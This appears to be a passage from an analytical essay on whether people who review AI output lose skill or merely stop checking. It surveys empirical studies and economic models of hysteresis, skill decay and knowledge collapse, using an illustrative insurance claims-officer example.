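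Okumura and colleagues likewise found that Japanese doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Okumura study lasted three years, so ordinary gains in experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

### People who never learned, and people who gave up

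Experiments with learners have a cleaner design because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. But they don't test whether people lose existing skills, since a novice who does badly without AI may never have learned the skill.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to work with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. Shen and Tamkin found no significant time saving from AI on average.

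This is good evidence that AI can prevent people from learning to find errors, but not that experienced reviewers forget how. It also does not hold for every kind of training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it, and reports that AI training improved the quality of their later work. The study assessed only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training.

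*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites a result similar to Shen and Tamkin's. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, although a version that guided them instead of giving answers did less harm. The experiment varied how the students practised but not what a right answer was worth to them, so a low score could reflect less learning or less effort in the test.

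Liu and colleagues went further by recording when people gave up. In their first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. A second experiment with 585 people added a test at the start. Subtracting the shares of problems solved and skipped from the total gives the share answered wrongly.

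| Last three problems | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI earlier | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| First experiment, AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| Second experiment, no AI earlier | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Second experiment, AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 19% |

Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in both experiments. The gap in the second experiment is smaller but more trustworthy because of how the researchers excluded participants. In the first, they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had copied the AI's answers. In the second, they based exclusions on the opening test. The difference in skipping was then no longer significant overall, but it was significant among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

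Skipping can depend on ability as well as motivation, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of motivation alone because a wrong answer carried no penalty. Somebody who cannot multiply fractions has a good reason to skip, and somebody who can may enter a careless guess instead. The rest of the gap may reflect recent practice rather than lost skill. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, but the group without AI had just practised them on every problem and had seen the right answer after each mistake.

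Paying half the participants in each group for every right answer on the last three problems would have distinguished lack of effort from lack of skill much better, because it would have added the high-stakes condition that the experiment lacks. The bonus experiment with distorted photographs varied the pay but did not measure what people could do before they had AI.

### What developers say about checking less

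Unlike scores, interviews can show whether people know that they are checking less, and why. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and several described withdrawing effort. One had examined the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another accepted code without evaluating it and said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when a task mattered little.

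*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports similar accounts from interviews with 17 developers. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or checked the AI's plan closely and assumed the AI had followed it. Effort also rose with the stakes. A developer whose code was part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the AI "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter. The paper describes such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone can read, not as laziness.

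Some of these developers lacked skill instead. One trusted the AI on libraries the developer had never used. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. This developer reviewed every line, found that it looked fine, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." A manager who measured only effort would have been satisfied with that review.

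Self-reports are limited because people can describe only the lapses they noticed. One of the 12 users said that when busy, "I might not even realize". Saying you chose not to read something is also more flattering than saying you could not have understood it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used AI agents regularly, so they may not resemble reviewers who had no say in adopting the AI.

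In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants reviewed AI-written Python code that sometimes contained a defect the standard checks did not reveal. Their confidence could be misleading, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. When the same person fixed one defect and missed another, they usually reported checking the first more thoroughly.

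The researchers also traced what each participant did, which separates effort from skill without any change in the stakes. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden defects, and these failures arose at different points:

| Where the review failed | Defects | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 | Effort |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Either |
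| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Skill |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 | Skill |
| Recognised the defect and did not fix it | 4 | Skill |

The last column is an interpretation, and the largest group remains ambiguous. A programmer who only reruns the supplied example may be saving effort or may not know what else to test. Among the clear cases, more failures reflect a lack of skill than a lack of effort, the opposite of what the interviews suggest. The results by experience also point to skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

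Other results suggest a lack of effort. Participants spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and less than six on those where they missed it. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the AI had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task the AI got right came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people. If the difference is real, it must come from how closely participants looked, because they wouldn't lose their programming skill within one task.

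### What a full test would take

None of these studies varies the stakes, let alone both the stakes and the presence of AI among professional reviewers, so each can rule out only some explanations.

| Study | Who took part | AI removed? | Compared with | What a low score could mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced endoscopists | On some days | Their own earlier results | Lost skill, less effort or busier clinics |
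| Pedersen and colleagues | Endoscopists | For good | Their own earlier results | Lost skill that practice had not restored |
| Bastani and colleagues | School students | For the test | Students without AI | Less learning or less effort |
| Shen and Tamkin | Software developers | For the quiz | Developers without AI | Skill never acquired |
| Liu and colleagues | Online participants | For the last problems | People without AI | Giving up or less practice |
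| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | No | Their own other tasks | Too few checks or the wrong ones |

A large employer could run the missing experiment. For example, an insurer with 20 officers could plant bad claims in 2% of the test queue. If each officer handled 200 claims in each of the four conditions, there would be 80 bad claims per condition, and every officer would finish in less than two months. If the insurer paid a bonus of 1,000 for each bad claim caught under high stakes, and officers caught 60% of them, the bonuses would total 96,000, about what the insurer loses when ten errors get through. The results would be somewhat less precise than 80 independent claims suggest, because outcomes tend to be similar across claims handled by the same officer.

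The insurer could run these conditions at any time, except the one that supplies the original 80%, which needs officers who haven't worked with the AI. Once every officer has worked with it for a year, no such officers remain, so the insurer has to test its officers under high stakes before it introduces the AI, or keep a group who work without it.

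## How disengagement turns into lasting skill loss

A claims officer who stops reading because it isn't worth her time also stops practising. If her detection rate falls as a result, reading becomes even less worthwhile, and she may never start again.

The fixed-check model can describe skill loss with one change, which is to make the officer's detection rate, h, depend on whether she has been checking. She still checks only if q·h·B_d is at least c. Suppose h stays at 80% while she checks and drifts down towards 40% while she does not. When she stops checking, her checking threshold, c/(h·B_d), then rises from 2.5% towards 5%.

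Suppose the AI errs in 4% of claims and she reads them all. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, and she stops reading them. A few years later the insurer launches a new type of policy that the AI handles badly, and the error rate rises to 3%. An officer who had stayed in practice would read every claim, because a check would prevent an average loss of 6 and cost 5. Her own checks would now prevent an average loss of only 3, so she keeps approving everything unread. Economists call this hysteresis, a change that persists after its cause has been reversed.

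| AI error rate | Officer in practice | Officer out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Stops checking and loses skill | Does not check |
| 2.5% to 5% | Checks and keeps her skill | Does not check and stays unskilled |
| Above 5% | Checks and keeps her skill | Checks and regains her skill |

When the AI's error rate is between 2.5% and 5%, two officers with the same job, pay and AI can permanently differ in whether they check its work. At a 3% error rate, the practised officer checks and leaves errors in 0.6% of claims, which costs the insurer an average of 60 per claim. The unpractised officer doesn't check and leaves errors in 3% of claims, at an average cost of 300 per claim.

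The width of this band depends on the kind of check. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a penalty of 250 for wrongly overriding, it runs from 4.9% to 9.5%. If checking is graded, an officer's threshold rises from 1.24% to 3.9% when her effort of 5 finds 40% of errors instead of 80%. The lower part of that band may not be stable, though, because the brief looks that are worthwhile there may not give her enough practice to maintain her skill.

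### How long she can go without practice

At an error rate of 3%, the officer checks the AI's work only if her detection rate is at least c/(q·B_d), or 67%. Above that threshold, practice brings her detection rate back to 80%, but below it she never starts checking and her rate falls to 40%.

Suppose that without practice she loses half of her remaining advantage over the 40% floor every 12 months. After t months, her detection rate is

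h = 40% + 40% × 2^(−t/12).

It falls below 67% after seven months. If the error rate returns to 3% before then, she resumes checking and suffers no lasting harm. If it returned to 4%, the tipping point would be 50%, and she could go two years without practice. Slower decay gives her proportionally more time, so if she lost half of her advantage every four years, she would stay above 67% for more than two years.

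The trap also shrinks if she retains more skill. With a floor of 70% instead of 40%, the band would run only from 2.5% to 2.9%, and she would always resume checking at 3%. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of whole populations, where preserving practice during AI-assisted work weakens the link between using AI and losing skill. If people retain enough skill, the second stable state disappears.

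### Why a bonus can come too late

A practised officer will check at an error rate of 3% if her stake, the amount she loses for each missed error, is at least 208. It is already 250. An officer whose detection rate has fallen to 40% needs a stake of 417. The insurer needs to keep the stake that high only temporarily, because she relearns as she checks. The table assumes that three months of checking closes half of the gap between her current detection rate and 80%.

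| Months without practice | Detection rate | Stake needed to restart | Months of checking before 250 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 68% | 244 | 0 |
| 12 | 60% | 278 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 50% | 333 | 3.5 |
| 36 | 45% | 370 | 4.2 |
| Many years | 40% | 417 | 4.8 |

Suppose the insurer pays her 100 for each error she finds, on top of the usual penalty for missing one. This raises her stake to 350. If the bonus lasts three months and starts after a year without practice, she passes the tipping point in less than two months and keeps reading after the bonus ends. If it starts after two years, she begins reading again but has reached only 65% when the bonus ends, so she stops. After three years, the bonus has no effect. A slightly larger and longer bonus would have worked even then, but an insurer that first tried this one after three years might conclude that its officers do not respond to money.

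Even the most expensive restart in the table would cost the insurer far less than the errors it prevents. With 500 claims a month, the insurer would pay a bonus of 167 for each of about 40 errors over nearly five months, or about 6,600 in total. Those errors would otherwise have cost it about 400,000. The trap therefore lasts only if the insurer does not know about it. That is quite possible, because the officer approved nearly everything before the error rate rose and still does.

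She can prevent the loss without reading every claim. If practice and decay work in proportion to the share of claims she reads, reading a third of them would keep her detection rate at 67%. If she relearned four times as fast, reading a ninth would be enough. But she also needs errors to practise on, and at an error rate of 1%, a third of her monthly claims would contain fewer than two errors.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, build this shortage of practice into their model. If the AI fails with probability π, and γ and φ are the speeds of forgetting and learning, the share of the workflow that must pass through a worker to maintain her skill is

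γ/(φπ + γ).

With the speeds assumed in one illustration, this share is 63% when the AI fails 35% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. These figures are not estimates for any real job. Failures in this model are also obvious to everyone, unlike a wrong recommendation that looks right. An insurer could make up for the scarcity of real errors by adding sentinel items, which are cases with planted errors.

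### An officer who thinks ahead

So far the officer has considered only the current claim. But checking a claim also makes her better at checking later ones, and if she values this, she may start checking again without any bonus.

At an error rate of 3% and a detection rate of 40%, each check leaves her 2 worse off. This loss shrinks as she relearns, and she begins to gain after 4.8 months, having lost about 1,950 in total. Her later gains, which approach 1 per claim, offset that total after about a year. If she expects to stay longer than that, she is better off relearning.

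More generally, let L be the average number of months she expects to remain in the job, with the same chance of leaving each month, and let r be the speed at which she relearns. She restarts if the AI error rate is at least

c / (B_d × [80% − 40%/(1 + rL)]).

The expression in square brackets is her average detection rate over the rest of her time in the job.

| Expected time left in the job | Restarts at, if half the gap closes in 3 months | Restarts at, if half the gap closes in 12 months |
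|---|---|---|
| Ignores the future | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 months | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 12 months | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 24 months | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Unlimited | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Fast relearning nearly removes the trap of lasting skill loss for an officer who looks ahead, but it makes no difference for one who ignores the future, because she never starts relearning.

Even if the officer plans ahead, she has no reason to read claims if the error rate will stay below 2.5%, because even a fully skilled officer would lose more than she gains by checking at such low rates. If she expects the rate to rise again, she might read some claims at a loss now to keep her skill for later.

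Real workers may not think this way. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Poulidis and colleagues (2025) in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term harm. An officer would also have to know how quickly she forgets and relearns, which hardly anybody does.

### Who bears the loss when staff move

An officer who expects to leave in six months has little reason to regain a skill that only her present employer rewards. But if other insurers would pay more for the skill, she could benefit from it for the rest of her career. Being able to change employers therefore gives her more reason to stay in practice, but gives her present employer less reason to pay for that practice.

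Gary Becker argued in 1962, as Singh and colleagues explain, that an employer in a competitive labour market will not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere, because it must raise the trained worker's wage to match her new value or lose her. The worker pays instead, by accepting lower wages while she trains. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in 1999 that employers may pay if wages rise more slowly than productivity, because they then keep part of the gain.

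In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm decides how much work to route through people who are less productive than the AI. Doing so lowers output now but builds their skill. A firm whose workers cannot leave wants only a fallback for when the AI fails, so it gives the most practice to the least skilled, who improve most. If two firms compete for workers and both pay the standard wage, a firm can also attract people by offering work they learn from. Firms have the most reason to do this for more skilled workers, so practice can shift towards them. When workers care little about what a job teaches, their ability to leave only reduces the practice firms provide.

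Managers may also have shorter time horizons than their staff. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) compare a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker planning a ten-year career. With their illustrative numbers, the manager would choose to use AI for 26% of the work, while the worker would choose 14%. The manager's choice leaves the worker with about 75% of her potential skill in the long run, compared with 86% under her own choice. They call a deployment an augmentation trap if it makes the worker's lifetime welfare lower than without AI. In their model, a worker who decides for herself never falls into this trap, because she can always choose not to use AI.

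The gap widens if the worker values her skill for reasons the employer ignores. In Caosun and Aral's example, a software engineer in a city with many employers will resist work that erodes her skill, while one in a company town has less reason to object.

An organisation can fall into the same trap as a worker. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a manager sees the savings on wages but not the later cost of lost expertise, so the trap is "chosen because the account in which it would appear does not exist". The claims insurer likewise records how quickly officers process claims, but not what their detection rate would be if they tried.

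### Hysteresis in older economics

Economists studied similar traps long before AI. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) considered a firm that must pay a one-off cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm enters only when the price is well above its running costs and leaves only when it is well below them. Between those two prices, the firm stays in the market only if it is already there. Dixit found that the gap between the two prices was significant even when the one-off costs were small.

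The officer's early losses from checking resemble a cost of entry that starts small and grows the longer she has been idle. Dixit's reasoning about uncertainty also applies to an officer who looks ahead. If she suspects that the insurer will soon fix the AI's problem with the new policies, she may wait before investing in skill she might not need. A short-sighted officer gets stuck even without uncertainty, just because her checks have become less effective.

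Christopher Pissarides showed in 1992 that a temporary fall in employment can have lasting effects if people lose skills while out of work. Employers then expect less from the average applicant and create fewer jobs, so unemployment lasts longer and more people lose skills. The officer, by contrast, loses practice while keeping her job, which makes the loss harder to notice.

### Recent models of skill and reliance on AI

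Several 2026 models contain a similar loop between skill and reliance on AI. In most of them, practice raises skill and reliance lowers it, but the models differ in what makes people rely on AI.

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) assume that people delegate more when the AI's work turns out better than their own. With s for a person's skill, a for the AI's skill and p for the share of tasks delegated, their equations are

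ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D·p·s]

dp/dt = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²],

where D is the strength of forgetting and k the speed at which reliance adapts. The first equation says that doing tasks raises skill and delegating them lowers it. In the second, (1 − s)² and (1 − a)² measure how far the person's work and the AI's fall short of perfect.

If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If people adjust how much they delegate based on results, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. For example, when D is 2, someone exactly as good as an AI with skill 0.5 loses all their skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both have skill 0.9, starting with just over 5% is enough. A better AI is more likely to make people dependent, even though the model doesn't penalize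 effort or include pressure from employers to use AI.

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) assumes that workers copy more successful colleagues. If expert work is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1, but a group that has lost its skills returns to unaided work only when AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. If workers relearn twice as fast, the group returns when AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.49.

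In Lambiotte's model, the speed of forgetting has no effect on either threshold, but it determines how easily a group shifts from one outcome to the other when both are possible. In one simulation, he temporarily doubled the value of AI-assisted work, as a period of low prices might. Assuming workers reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week boost had no lasting effect, but a 17-week boost always left the group dependent on AI. The critical length was 37 weeks when skills eroded a quarter as fast and 11 weeks when they eroded four times as fast.

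Lambiotte also shows that groups with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on who holds the skill. In his main example, a unit of skill had about three times as much influence if it belonged to somebody still working without AI. An insurer that tracked only its officers' average detection rate could miss this difference.

The model closest to the claims officer's choice is that of Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*. Their workers put in just enough effort to fill the gap between what the task is worth doing and what their skill and the AI already provide. Effort makes it more likely that a worker moves up to the next skill level, and forgetting moves workers down at a constant rate. With two levels, the share of time a worker spends at the upper one is

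rate of moving up / (rate of moving up + rate of moving down).

If the monthly rates are 20% and 5%, this share is 80%. If better AI leads her to put in less effort and the first rate drops to 5%, the share falls to 50%.

Aouad and colleagues prove that better AI can lower long-run productivity if skills fade fast enough and the AI reduces skill development by a larger percentage than it raises immediate productivity. They consider this unlikely for foundational skills, which fade slowly, and more likely for new or advanced ones. They model workers as short-sighted but report that the result also holds for workers who plan ahead.

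Unlike the claims example, this model has no permanent trap. A worker always has some chance of moving up in skill, even with no effort, so the long-run mix of skills does not depend on where people started. If the AI disappeared, skill would eventually recover. A productivity loss is therefore not evidence of hysteresis, and an employer needs to know whether it faces hysteresis or only a productivity loss before paying for a restart.

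Caosun and Aral model a decision-maker who weighs present output against future skill. Over time, a worker's skill approaches their potential multiplied by the share of work they do without AI. In the example of an AI that helps everyone equally, the decision-maker adopts it if it contributes more than 0.75 times a fully skilled worker's output. Unless it contributes more than 1.25 times that output, the long-run result is worse than without AI. The decision-maker knows this and accepts it for the early gains.

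Foresight narrows the trap in the claims example, but even with this far-sighted decision-maker there can be two stable states if the AI helps unskilled workers much more than skilled ones. In another example, workers who start below a third of their potential lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

### When the lost knowledge belongs to everyone

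An officer who finds an unusual exclusion may tell her colleagues about it. If she stops reading, her colleagues also learn less. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study this effect in whole communities.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and knowledge of one's own situation. People gain both by making an effort to learn, and the general knowledge adds to a stock that later generations share. AI recommendations remove much of the need to study one's own situation, so people make less effort. Their own decisions may still improve, but they add less to the shared knowledge and have no reason to take that loss into account.

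If effort responds strongly enough to incentives, the community can end up with either a high level of general knowledge or none. A more accurate AI widens the range of starting points from which knowledge collapses to zero, and above some level of accuracy, collapse is the only outcome. Better ways of pooling what people learn have the opposite effect.

Even if reviewers foresaw what would happen to their own skill, the problem would remain, because most of the benefit of maintaining it goes to others. New officers could still join a team in which nobody has noticed an unusual exclusion for years.

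Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making AI recommendations less precise. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, this generally takes a temporary moratorium to rebuild knowledge above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The cap is needed because the moratorium doesn't remove the cause of the decline. A temporary bonus for the claims officer has the same limitation. It can restore her checking if the AI's error rate stays at 3%, but she will stop again if the rate falls back to 1%.

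*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions. It also objects that the collapse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives, which they do not measure, and on the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address that assumption in an extension where AI generates some knowledge of its own, and collapse can still occur but leaves some general knowledge intact. The objection about effort is more serious, because without a measurement nobody can tell which communities are at risk.

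The table compares what drives each model.

| Model | Why people rely on AI | Does the decision-maker plan ahead? | Possible lasting trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims officer | Checking does not pay | Only in the extended version | Yes |
| Huang and Vishnoi | AI did better than they did | No | Yes |
| Lambiotte | Colleagues who use AI do better | No | Yes |
| Aouad and colleagues | AI makes effort less valuable | Not in the main version | No |
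| Caosun and Aral | Output now outweighs skill later | Yes | In some cases |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | AI advice replaces learning | No | Yes, for shared knowledge |

### Which numbers are known

Lambiotte has not fitted his model to data, and Huang and Vishnoi say theirs describes qualitative patterns. The speeds and the 40% floor in the claims example are invented. Most of these models define skill as the ability to do a task without AI. That ability may fade faster or slower than the ability to find an AI's errors.

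*The enrichment paradox* (2026) infers the speed of forgetting from an observed loss of capability, using the formula

−ln(1 − proportional decline)/time.

Detection in the Polish colonoscopy study fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in about three months. If the whole fall was lost skill, the formula gives a monthly loss rate of about 8%, enough to halve a doctor's skill in nine months. If only half of the fall was lost skill, halving would take 19 months. If none of it was, the study provides no evidence about forgetting. The formula also assumes that skill would eventually fall to zero, which nobody has shown for experienced doctors.

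Relearning has not been measured well either. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did much better in their second round, which suggests that reviewers can improve quickly once they see their mistakes. But the study did not establish that the programmers were recovering a skill they had lost.

*The enrichment paradox* calls for randomised trials that vary access to AI and track people's skills over time. These trials would also need a high-stakes condition. They would have to return some participants to regular practice and keep testing them in order to estimate relearning.

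The most useful thing to find out about a short-sighted reviewer is how much skill remains after years without practice, because that sets the top of the band. In the claims example, an officer whose detection rate stayed at 60% would start checking again at an error rate of 3.3%, while one whose detection rate fell to 20% would not start until the error rate reached 10%.
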